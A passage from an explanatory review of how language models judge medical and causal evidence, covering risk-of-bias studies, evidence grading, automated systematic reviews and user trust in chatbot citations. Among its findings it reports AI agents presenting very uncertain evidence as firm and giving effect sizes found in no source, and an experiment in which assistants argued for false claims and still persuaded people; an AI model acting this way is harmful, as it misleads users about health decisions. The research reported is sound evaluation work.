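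Huang and colleagues also used the older tool to test whether models relied on the right evidence. Each model picked the sentences relevant to a judgement, then made the judgement. When the sentences closely matched those the experts chose, the judgement was still wrong in 19 to 40% of cases, depending on the model. In 32 to 48% of all cases, the judgement was right but the sentences did not closely match the experts' choice, which the researchers call a "blind guess".

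That label is sometimes unfair. In the paper's example, the question was about missing data. The experts chose a sentence giving the number of patients the trial planned to recruit, while Gemini chose two sentences about who was in the analysis and how the researchers filled in missing values. Gemini's choice seems at least as relevant.

### Words that look like signs of rigour

Trials usually have a standard structure and often describe their methods explicitly, while other studies can require more inference. In *Large Language Models for Full-Text Methods Assessment*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 180 full-text psychology and psychiatry papers that used mediation analysis, a way of testing whether one thing affects another through something in between, such as whether exercise reduces depression by improving sleep. Two experts had already answered 14 yes-or-no questions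 about each paper's methods and settled their disagreements by discussion.

GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, matched the agreed answers 87.5% of the time. Before discussion, individual experts matched the agreed answers 88.8% of the time, and the best of the seven experts did so 97.7% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because whenever both experts gave the same answer, that answer became the standard.

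Accuracy varied widely between questions. Models were 95 to 97% accurate on whether the researchers had randomised the supposed cause. They were over 90% accurate on whether the researchers had checked that a relationship was linear, but hardly any had, so "no" was nearly always right. Both the models and the best expert did very badly on the few papers where the answer was "yes". When models answered that a study had controlled for other variables arising after the supposed cause, they were right only 15 to 30% of the time, compared with 89% for the best expert.

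Many of the mistakes came from single words, such as "longitudinal" or "sensitivity", which models took as evidence of rigorous methods. A longitudinal study follows people over time, but it may still have measured the supposed cause and the intermediate step on the same day, which leaves their order unknown. GPT-5 read "in two experiments" as a sign of random assignment in a study that had put every participant through all the conditions. It made a similar mistake with a study of young offenders that used data from a randomised trial. The study analysed only the data collected at the start of the trial, so the randomisation was irrelevant to its result.

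More detailed instructions made GPT-5 much better at recognising formal causal methods, but had little effect on how well it detected whether a study discussed its assumptions. Models also did worse on longer papers. The fifth of papers that models assessed most accurately averaged 623 words, which is very short for a full article, so some of the extracted texts may have been incomplete.

### Grading evidence from memory

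People who ask a chatbot about a treatment rarely supply the studies. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested how well models rate the evidence without being given the studies. They had GPT-4o turn each of 8,533 Cochrane review abstracts into a question, with a reference answer of "yes", "no" or "no evidence" and one of five labels for the quality of the evidence. They then gave GPT-5 only the questions.

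GPT-5 gave the right answer 67.8% of the time but the right quality label only 38.8% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 60.3% and 32.1%. Since a model wrote the reference labels, some of them are wrong. The researchers checked 100 of the questions and answers by hand and found that 86 were fully consistent with the abstract.

The hardest answer to get right was "no evidence". GPT-5 gave that answer for only 37% of the 1,054 questions where it was correct, and 30% of its "no evidence" answers were right. Letting a model answer that there is no good evidence, a precaution suggested earlier, is therefore sensible but not enough.

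GPT-5's accuracy also rose with the number of citations to the review behind the question, from 59.1% for the least cited reviews to 79.1% for those with more than 100 citations. Age didn't seem to explain this, because accuracy did not rise steadily for older reviews. The models may have seen the findings of well-known reviews more often in training. But this is only an association, and highly cited reviews may deal with questions that have clearer answers. The result also doesn't show that models are better at grading the quality of well-known evidence, because it measures only the accuracy of their answers.

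Wang and Chen also had models rate recommendations from the American Heart Association on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the ratings followed the right order, but they were close together. Recommendations with the strongest evidence got about 4.1 to 4.2, and those based on limited data or expert opinion still got 3.6 to 3.8. A reader who saw only a rating in the lower range would probably think the evidence was fairly good.

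### A grade in the model's activations

A model might hold information about the strength of evidence that doesn't appear in its answers. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such information in 22 open models, using 20,611 medical claims graded high, moderate, low or very low.

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded these at the end of each claim and trained a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model. This one gave each activation a weight, added up the results and turned the totals into a probability for each grade. If a probe works on claims that it didn't see in training, the activations must contain something related to the grade. The four probabilities also give a single score for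 each claim:

score = (1 × p₁) + (2 × p₂) + (3 × p₃) + (4 × p₄)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four grades in order. Separately, each model had to state the grade in words.

The probe's typical accuracy was 47%. The models' stated grades were right 22% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the four grades at random. Including eight worked examples in the prompt made no real difference, though six of the models produced no usable grades without them.

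Those accuracy figures make the probe look better than it was. Almost half of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. The probe could learn from its training data that "low" was common, but the models did not have that information. The correlation with the true order of the grades is a fairer comparison. It was about 0.34 for the probe's score and −0.03 for the stated grades, so the activations contained some information about the true grades, while the stated grades contained practically none.

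Most of that information seems to be about wording. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim scored 78.9, while the typical probe scored 71.8. Adding the activations to the word classifier made it worse for all 22 models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (weights), gave the best probe, which would be odd if the probe were detecting a real understanding of evidence.

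The probe also failed on unfamiliar material. The claims came with three grading systems, and a probe trained on two of them scored 52 on the third, close to guessing. It had probably learned which vocabulary went with which source and topic. Tayebi Arasteh suggests using such a probe, or a text classifier that needs equally little compute, to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician. That might work for claims very similar to the training data, but there is little reason to trust it on other claims.

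The task may have been close to impossible, because the models saw each claim without the study behind it. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score ranked against the others. A sentence saying that a drug reduced pain gives almost no clue to that ranking, so a human expert might well have done badly too. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and none were closed commercial models. The results are a good reason to ignore a grade that one of these models gives to a bare claim, but they don't show how a stronger model would do with the full paper.

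### What to ask a model for

Giving the model the study makes a large difference. Wang and Chen took questions that GPT-5 had got wrong and gave it the abstract of the right review. It then answered 79% of them correctly, compared with only 23% when it was given three related abstracts from PubMed instead. The reference answers came from the review abstracts, so the 79% mainly shows that GPT-5 can read a conclusion it is given. For a reader who wants a study assessed, it still makes sense to attach the full paper and, for a trial, its registered plan.

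The best requests are for facts that the paper states, each with the passage that contains it.

| Ask for | The quoted passage should show |
|---|---|
| Design | How people came to be in each group, since the word "experiment" or "randomised" alone is not enough |
| Sample | Who took part, how many joined, and how many the analysis included |
| Comparison group | What the other group received, and who knew which group they were in |
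| Missing data | How many people in each group have no result, and why |
| Funding | Who paid for the study, and what interests the researchers declared |

Neither tool has a domain for funding, but funding can be a reason to look more closely at which results the researchers chose to report. Every request should allow "No information" as an answer. As before, the reader needs to search the paper for each quotation.

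A person, ideally one who knows the subject, should make some of the judgements, such as whether an unmeasured confounder could explain the result, whether people dropped out for reasons connected to how they were doing, and whether several minor concerns add up to a serious one. Experts also disagree about these questions, but they can give reasons that others can examine. A model can reliably look up how many women in the hormone trial stopped taking their tablets. But only the person asking knows whether the question is about prescribing hormones or taking them, which determines how much that number matters.

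## Weighing studies that disagree

Most causal questions have more than one study, and the studies often disagree. They are hardest to combine when a few are rigorous and many are weak. This was true of research on hormones and heart disease by 2002, and anyone who simply counted studies would have sided with the weaker, observational ones.

Weak studies are more numerous mainly because they are cheaper. A team with access to an existing cohort can run a new analysis in months, while a large trial has to recruit thousands of people and follow them for years. Having many studies would help if their errors were independent, since independent errors tend to cancel out. But observational studies of the same question often share a confounder. If healthier people choose a treatment in one country, they probably choose it in the next one too, so ten studies can all contain the same error and look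 like strong confirmation.

Null results tend to go unpublished, which is known as publication bias. Suppose 40 teams test a treatment that does nothing. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one of them will find a significant benefit by chance. If that team publishes and most of the others don't, the treatment will look effective in the published literature. An editorial by Al Hadidi (2026) lists publication bias, small samples and conflicting results as problems that systematic reviews are meant to overcome.

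Reviewers look for publication bias by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the large ones, so a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some results are missing. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes an automated review system that draws these plots, runs the related tests, and gives a warning when there are fewer than ten studies. A chatbot that has read a handful of search results usually has too few studies for this check to work.

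### Which sources models prefer

A model's choice of sources can add to the imbalance. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) cites earlier research whose title reports that language models reflect human citation patterns "with a heightened citation bias", meaning they favour papers that are already highly cited. Citations measure attention, and an older observational study has had more time to collect them than a newer trial that contradicts it. Wang and Chen's finding that GPT-5 did better on questions from highly cited reviews fits this pattern.

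Which articles an AI tool can access also matters. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. It advises researchers to check whether the results leave out older articles or some publishers' journals, and to judge each article's importance themselves. In politics, *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) found that small models from 2024 tended to cite left-leaning news outlets.

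None of these studies measured whether models quote weak causal studies more often than strong ones. They probably do, because there are more weak studies to quote.

### Five studies against one

An invented example shows how much the method of combining studies matters. Five observational studies each find that people who take a supplement have 0.70 times the same risk of a stroke as people who don't. One randomised trial finds a risk ratio of 1.00, or no effect. Each observational study has a standard error of 0.05, and the smaller trial has one of 0.10. These standard errors measure how much the logarithm of the risk ratio would vary by chance. The logarithm is used because halving a risk and doubling it are then equally far from no effect.

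Ordinary pooling takes an average in which precise studies count for more:

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

pooled log risk ratio = sum of (weight × log risk ratio) ÷ sum of weights

Each observational study gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05² = 400, for a total of 2,000. The trial gets 1 ÷ 0.10² = 100, which is less than 5% of the combined weight. The logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357 and the logarithm of 1.00 is 0, so the pooled value is (2,000 × −0.357) ÷ 2,100 = −0.340. This converts back to a risk ratio of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.74.

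Reviewers often use a random-effects model instead, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. That barely helps here, since it gives 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the version, and even weighting all six studies equally gives only 0.74.

These methods treat the five observational studies as five separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that they all share one bias of unknown size and direction, with a standard error of 0.3. A bias of that size would multiply or divide the risk ratio by about 1.35. Averaging the five studies reduces the variance from chance error to 0.05² ÷ 5 = 0.0005, but the shared bias still adds 0.3² = 0.09. The five studies together then have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.0905, or about 11, against the trial's 100. The pooled value is (11 × −0.357) ÷ 111 = −0.035, a risk ratio of 0.97.

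| Standard error of the shared bias | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary pooling) | 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 to 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.80 to 1.16 |

Adding more studies of the same kind doesn't change this. With 50 observational studies instead of five, ordinary pooling gives 0.70 with an even narrower interval, while the calculation with a shared bias of 0.3 still gives 0.97. If the original five studies each had a separate bias of the same typical size instead of a shared one, some of the biases would cancel and the result would be 0.88.

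The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.3, because it is a judgement. It can't be estimated from the five studies, since studies that share a bias agree as closely as studies that are all correct. The value isn't extreme, given that the gap between the nurses' study and the final result of the hormone trial was about 0.7 on the same scale. But someone determined to dismiss observational research could always pick a bigger number, and trials can be biased too. The calculation is most useful for showing how much the conclusion depends on an assumption that ordinary pooling leaves out.

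A model that reads six abstracts and reports that "most studies find a benefit" relies on the same assumption as ordinary pooling but does not calculate a pooled estimate.

### Giving models the same studies as the experts

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) tests how well models weigh studies they are given. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. A typical question is whether stroke prevention is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models received the studies that the reviewers had relied on, but not the review itself. They had the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and only the abstracts of the rest. They could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

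The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the review on 62.4% of the questions (95% confidence interval 56 to 68%), and GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 scored only about 32% when it had to answer from memory, so the studies clearly helped, but missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why no model got a perfect score. Three clinicians who each answered 20 of the questions from the same material, spending about ten minutes on each, averaged 72%. Their 60 answers are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that 100% was not a realistic target.

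Accuracy rose with the reviewers' evidence grade and with agreement among the studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, pointed to the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack the scepticism that experts apply to poor evidence.

The agreement figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because DeepSeek V3 itself decided which answer each study supported. For a question with only one study, that is close to asking the model the same thing twice, so its two answers would usually match. When two clinicians repeated the exercise on a sample, they agreed with DeepSeek V3 about 74% of the time. At least part of the link with evidence grades arises because poor evidence often leads reviewers to answer "uncertain effect", which is hard for anyone to predict and which the models rarely chose.

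None of the 24 models correctly answered a question about whether daily testing of pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID case led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also relied on a figure for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

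Another question that no model answered in line with the review was whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the group taking the drug and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug worked. But that would require the drug group to improve more than the placebo group, and the reviewers found no difference when they compared the two directly.

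DeepSeek V3 could also be too cautious. Three trials compared closing a small hole in the heart with drug treatment to prevent strokes, and none found a significant benefit from closure in its main analysis. Most models answered "no difference", in line with the review. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one trial had found a benefit in a secondary analysis that no longer compared the groups as randomised. Such errors may therefore depend less on how sceptical a model is than on how well it distinguishes important doubts from minor ones.

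### Asking for grades

A natural remedy is to tell the model to grade the evidence. Polzak and colleagues told the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer and gave it a table ranking study designs from systematic reviews of trials down to expert opinion. The model first summarised each article, noting its design, population and grade, then answered from the summaries.

This helped the five models that had done worst with the basic prompt, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the evidence grade. The drop doesn't show that grading itself did harm, because the prompt also had models answer from their own summaries, which can lose details from the original text. The table also couldn't help much with the COVID question, where the study was a randomised trial and the problem was missing data.

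Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested scepticism more directly in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They chose 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment in both the questions and the studies with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug. They tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

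The models often answered "uncertain" about these treatments when they weren't given the studies, but when they were, they mostly gave the answer that fitted the original treatment. One model, given "SIM card" as a treatment, suggested that this might mean a flat, absorbable material. A prompt encouraging scepticism made models answer "uncertain" more often, but not much more for absurd treatments than for real ones. The difference averaged less than 13 percentage points for every model.

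The models' behaviour is partly defensible, because a question that begins "Given these studies" invites an answer based on the studies, and Mo and colleagues accept that people usually want a model to follow the supplied text. Still, a doctor who read a trial of heroin as a blood pressure drug would at least mention that something was odd.

### Why automated reviews report better results

Other studies suggest that models can already beat people at producing systematic reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents otto-SR, which screens articles and extracts their data. It identified 96.7% of the relevant articles, compared with 81.7% for the usual pair of human reviewers, and was about as good as they were at rejecting irrelevant ones. The data it extracted were 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for people. It reproduced and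 updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which the researchers equate to about 12 years of human work.

A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* adds that otto-SR found 114 eligible studies for those reviews, compared with the original authors' 64. Some of the extra studies were presumably published after the original searches. With the new data, two of the reviews gained a statistically significant result, and one lost a result that had been significant.

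According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system uses models such as GPT-4.1, which scored only 60.4% on MedEvidence. The two results are compatible because the tasks are different:

| | MedEvidence | otto-SR |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The studies behind one conclusion | Thousands of search results and fixed rules for inclusion |
| What the model does | Reaches a verdict on the evidence as a whole | Selects articles, extracts data and rates risk of bias |
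| Who or what combines the results | The model, in words | Statistical software |
| Human checks | None before scoring | Two people reviewed discrepancies in the 12 Cochrane reviews |

Screening and extraction have a definite answer for each item, but they are long and repetitive, so people get tired and make mistakes. A model can copy the risk ratios from five studies into a table without deciding whether the studies share a bias. If they do, the average will also be biased, even though the software calculates it correctly, as the invented example shows.

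The later version also reports near-perfect agreement on risk of bias for trials, with a score of 0.98, which is hard to reconcile with the results in the previous section. The measure, Gwet's AC2, may partly explain the high score, because it can count near misses as partial agreement and stays high when most judgements fall in the same category. The reference judgements were also taken from the original reviews and checked by adjudicators. Lin and Yeh note that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as a judge. As of 2026, nobody outside the project can try the system, because its developers have not released it.

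Lin and Yeh's system, meta-pipe, keeps a person in charge of the steps that seem hardest, judging by the MedEvidence results. Claude screens the articles and extracts the data, which the statistical language R then pools. The system copies the estimates directly from R's output into the draft, so the model cannot invent them. A person must approve the question, settle disputes over which studies to include, choose the type of analysis, grade the evidence and interpret the result. Lin and Yeh cite an earlier survey of 37 studies in which language models covered 10 of the 13 steps of a review. The other three were planning the review, judging the certainty of the evidence and interpreting it.

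This division of labour makes sense, but Lin and Yeh report no tests of whether it works. They also point out that errors can build up over the course of a review. If each of ten steps were 95% accurate and the errors were independent, only about 60% of reviews would have no errors. They consider this estimate too pessimistic, since people catch some errors and others do little damage.

### When the model has to do everything

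Someone who asks a chatbot about a treatment is usually asking it to find the studies, weigh them and write the conclusion. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on all three steps with questions from Cochrane reviews. They blocked Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review came out so that the agents couldn't look up the review.

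The test splits each agent's answer and each review's conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall is the share of the review's facts that the agent covers. The F1 score is high only when both precision and recall are high. In the September 2026 results, based on 185 recent reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 at 0.411, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 0.324, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.299. The best system in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 on an earlier set of reviews.

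The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring works, but it isn't a human benchmark because nobody wrote new conclusions. Low scores can also have causes other than bad judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall and lowest precision of the newest models, which could mean that it wrote more, since true statements that the review never mentions count against precision. The block also removed any page containing the word "Cochrane", which could include a good trial report that mentions an earlier review.

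To see where the agents failed, Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 attempts. Eighteen contained errors in weighing or combining the evidence, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was, or giving an effect size that appeared in none of the sources. Only six contained errors in finding or choosing sources. The sample is small, but the result fits the contrast between MedEvidence and otto-SR.

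The researchers also tested products that people already use, without blocking anything. Google AI Overview scored 0.384 and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56.3% of Google AI Overview's answers and 50.8% of OpenEvidence's. Those rates partly reflect length, since an answer with more facts has more chances to contradict the review. When GPT-5.1 answered from memory, about 4% of its facts contradicted the review, but it gave 47 facts per answer, so there were roughly two contradictions in each.

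### Four sources and an impossible number

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied what makes a model favor one source over others. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting figures, and asked the model for its best estimate. In one thread, an investment firm wanted to know what share of a software company's customers stay. A senior partner, an analyst at the firm, a bank and one of the company's customers each gave a figure. Other threads were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

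The researchers varied how the analyst presented the estimate. The analyst gave a bare number, described a sensible method, described that method with valid or impossible statistics, or used technical jargon that didn't suit the problem. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

To measure how far the analyst moved the answer, they used a Source Preference Index:

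index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. In one case, the other three sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 52 to 55%. Using the midpoint of 53.5, the index is (53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82) = −28.5 ÷ −33 = 0.86. A high index is not necessarily a mistake, since an analyst with data may deserve more weight than three people with none.

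In this case, though, the analyst's statistics were impossible. The message gave a 95% confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03%, only 0.06 percentage points wide, from 2,400 customer accounts. The width of such an interval is roughly:

2 × 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 2,400) = 0.04

A plausible interval would be 4 percentage points wide, from about 47% to 51%, which is nearly 70 times as wide as the analyst's. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, an interval of 0.06 points would require more than 10 million accounts.

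When the models were given only the analyst's message and told to review the statistics, they identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the threads, they often missed it or ignored it. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still gave the analyst most of the weight. When the analyst was the only dissenter, valid statistics increased the analyst's influence beyond what a description of the method did, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase, averaged over all three topics.

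That average hides a difference between topics. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the total influence on the model's answer, across all the patterns of agreement they tested. An equal share would be 25%. These are the figures for customer retention:

| Model | Method only (%) | Method and valid statistics (%) | Method and impossible statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
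| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 |
| Qwen 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35 | 65 | 51 |

The impossible interval made almost no difference to how much credit Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst. A careful person might have given the analyst less credit because of it.

The advertising thread is weak evidence because its flaw was so technical that models rarely spotted it even in isolation. The disease thread supports the researchers better, because the analyst in it reported a correlation of 0.97, which is higher than such data could produce. Five of the six models usually recognised this error in isolation, yet in the thread all six gave the analyst more influence than when the analyst reported the valid figure of 0.71.

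The instructions may also explain part of the difference between isolation and threads, because the models were told to review statistics in one setting and to produce an estimate in the other.

### Do warnings only make models distrust everything?

Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the threads. A general request to evaluate all sources critically did nothing useful. In a statistical prompt, they told the model to check that each source's numbers were consistent and to "flag any source where the numbers don't add up". They also tried a checklist that specified the exact checks, including the width of confidence intervals. They conclude that "no prompting condition produces selective discernment", only blanket scepticism.

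Their own figures don't quite support that. The table shows the Source Preference Index for an analyst who disagreed with everyone else, calculated from the starting values and changes they report.

| Model | No added prompt: impossible | No added prompt: valid | Statistical prompt: impossible | Statistical prompt: valid | Checklist: impossible | Checklist: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
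| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With the statistical prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's trust in impossible statistics fell by 0.24, but its trust in valid ones fell by only 0.05. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's trust fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, although it raised trust in both kinds for Qwen and OLMo.

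Opus 4.5 seems to have become more selective, because its trust in valid and impossible figures changed by clearly different amounts, whereas blanket scepticism would have lowered both about equally. Sonnet 4.5 became much more suspicious of everything, and whenever a prompt reduced a model's trust in valid figures, it reduced trust in impossible ones too. These results call for some caution because the researchers give no margins of error for the changes, and the checklist told the models what kind of flaw to look for, which a reader wouldn't normally know. The statistical prompt is closer to something a reader could write, but only Opus 4.5 responded to it in a clearly selective way.

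### Splitting up the work

These results suggest having a model check each study separately before asking it what the studies show together. Each check would cover whether the interval is plausible for the sample size and whether the researchers compared the groups with each other. None of these experiments tested the full sequence, but models caught far more problems when they examined one source at a time.

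The next step is to group the studies by the mistakes they could share. Five cohort studies that all failed to measure income belong in one group, even if they come from different countries. A model can suggest the groups, but someone who knows the subject should check them, because models readily accept variables as confounders.

If the studies are similar enough to combine, a spreadsheet or short program should do the arithmetic, once for all the studies and once for only the most rigorous ones. If the two results differ as much as 0.71 and 1.00, the disagreement is the finding to report. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* recommends treating any synthesis written by an AI tool as a list of claims to verify. A claim that "most studies agree" should be among the first checked.

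## How non-experts read a causal answer

Someone who asks a chatbot whether hormones protect the heart will usually decide what to do with the answer without opening the trial report or comparing confidence intervals. Researchers have studied such decisions using conversation records, experiments and surveys, but few of these studies deal specifically with causal claims.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as how dependable a person thinks a chatbot is, while reliance is a behaviour, such as taking a supplement because the chatbot recommended it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses an older model by Lee and See, in which trust should match what a system can do. People who trust it too much accept its errors, and people who trust it too little miss good answers.

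People can rely on an AI assistant even when they don't trust it. In a November 2026 experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people about the answers to scientific reasoning questions, sometimes by arguing for false claims. Participants were fairly good at judging which assistants were helpful and accurate, but an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61% of the time. The setting was unusual, since ordinary chatbots aren't normally meant to argue for false claims, and the persuasion rates were much higher than in comparable studies.

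Over-reliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, so researchers can measure it only when they know the right answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a related measure:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and a reader accepts 66 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The reader's over-reliance is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%, and false trust is 24 ÷ 90, or 27%. If a better model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the reader accepts 82 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, false trust falls to 9%. Over-reliance is still 80%, because the reader is no better at spotting errors.

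Over-reliance on causal claims is hard to measure because the accepted answer can change. In 2000, a researcher who used expert opinion as the standard might have counted belief that hormone therapy protects the heart as appropriate reliance, but a few years later the same belief would have counted as over-reliance. Experiments therefore tend to use exam questions or trivia, which have settled answers, though people may not react to them as they would to a health question.

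### Half a million real exchanges

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how users replied to chatbot answers. The study used 489,283 exchanges, each an answer and the user's next message, from two collections, ShareChat and WildChat, covering ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity between 2023 and 2025. In 368,644 of them, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. The percentages below are shares of these 368,644 exchanges.

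Of the answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address. Software identified these appeals to authority, and in a check of about 20 answers it had flagged, only 67% actually contained one. Applying that rate would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with an address.

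Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. They checked an answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and challenged it by claiming it was wrong or offering an alternative. A user who asks "Are you sure?" only gets another reply from the same model, so even the checks may not involve outside evidence.

Users varied widely around the average. In conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). A programmer quickly finds out if suggested code doesn't run, but someone who gets a wrong answer about heart disease may never learn that it was wrong.

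Answers with a web address were more likely to be followed by a check or challenge than answers without one. People who were already doubtful may have asked for links, so this association does not show that links make people more critical.

### What the records leave out

The 28.7% figure does not estimate how often people verify answers, because the records do not include clicks or visits to other websites. Biswas and Lin counted a user as accepting an answer if the next message continued without visible doubt, but that user might have checked the answer elsewhere, or privately disbelieved it and changed the subject.

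The data also omit answers that received no reply. People may close the chat without replying whether they believe the answer or leave to check it.

The 1.33% is also a poor guide to how often users saw a source. Chatbots can display sources in a separate panel, and those sources may disappear when someone saves or shares the conversation. The ChatGPT and Gemini exports lacked the source fields found in the Perplexity and Grok exports. Even for Perplexity, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source in the record, and the researchers can't tell whether one had appeared on screen.

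The labels also have problems. A language model sorted the users' replies, and one person who checked samples judged 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels correct. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed. The researchers also didn't assess whether the chatbots' answers were correct, so a user who disputed a correct answer was counted as "challenging" in the same way as one who caught an error. The records therefore can't be used to measure over-reliance.

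### Citations that few people check

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built their own website, which let them observe more. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their choice and received answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some participants got relevant links from a web search, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions. The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants saw the address only when they moved the mouse over one.

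Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. In their analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised the rating by 0.39 points, but random ones raised it by only about 0.13. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so random citations alone could have had no effect.

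However, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one until participants moved the mouse over it, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For those checks to explain the whole gap between 0.39 and 0.13, the checked answers would have had to score almost 3 points lower than the rest. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations, so much of the gap is probably due to chance differences between the groups. Most plausibly, numbers in brackets raised trust by roughly 0.4 points among people who mostly did not know what the numbers linked to.

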